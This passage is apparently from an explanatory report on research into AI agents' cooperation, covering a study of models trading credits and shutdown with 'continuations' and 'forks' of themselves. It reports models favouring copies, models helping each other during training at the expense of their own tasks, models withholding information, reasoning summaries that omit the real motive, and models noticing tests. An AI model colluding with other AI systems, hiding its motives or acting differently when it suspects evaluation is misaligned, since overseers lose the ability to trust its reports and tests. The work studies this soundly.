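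In Yadav and colleagues' game, models' scores ranged from 15 to 99 percent of the maximum when requests were automatic, although every model had the same instructions and payoffs. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves, and so largely from their training. The experiment does not show which part of the training caused it.

Agents may also cooperate because they see one another as copies. If A is certain that B will make the same choice in the favour game, then either both help and get 2 or both refuse and get 0. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives A a reason to help, because A's choice does not cause B's. An agent might also help a copy because they share goals, or because it cares about the copy for the copy's own sake.

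In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) aim to distinguish such motives. They cite recent incidents in which OpenAI models helped one another during training, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. The public evidence does not show whether those models valued one another's success or helped for other reasons.

In their experiment, a model has to earn credits to pay for its own upkeep and shuts down if it runs out. It chooses between options that affect its own credits or tasks and those of another model. The researchers vary one detail at a time:

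- They call the other model either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the first. In both cases, it has the same history up to that point, so it should be equally useful as a partner. If the model treats the two differently, usefulness can't be the reason.
- They tell the model that future partners will see its choices. If it becomes more generous, it is probably concerned about its reputation.
- They tell the model that they will repeat the test many times and measure success by its average credits. Cooperating with copies should then be especially attractive to a model that expects them to choose as it does.

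GPT-5.6 Sol often agreed to shut down so that a "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". It also gave other models more when its choices were public, but making them public did not make it more willing to shut down for those models. In the repeated test, it became more selfish, even towards copies. Its cooperation therefore seems to come from concern for its reputation and for models it regards as close to itself, not from an expectation that copies will choose alike. GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly the same way.

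Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued other models' credits as much as its own and would shut down to save those models, whether or not its choices were public. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that model shut down. In the repeated test, Fable valued credits for its copies more than credits for other models, as one would expect from a model that relies on its copies to make the same choices it does.

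The other simulations offer little evidence that being copies is enough to make agents cooperate. All ten agents in each of Yadav and colleagues' games ran the same model, and copies of o3 still withheld information from one another, though they may not have known they were copies.

What models write about their reasons does not settle the matter either. In several of Perrault and Wilder's comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour changed while the summaries of its reasoning barely mentioned the motive being tested. So o3's private notes, though useful evidence, may not reveal everything that influenced its choices.

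Models may also act differently if they suspect a test. In 19 percent of its ordinary responses, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial, compared with 4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Even when told it was being evaluated, GLM mentioned this only 46 percent of the time. Models may therefore recognise a test much more often than their written reasoning suggests.
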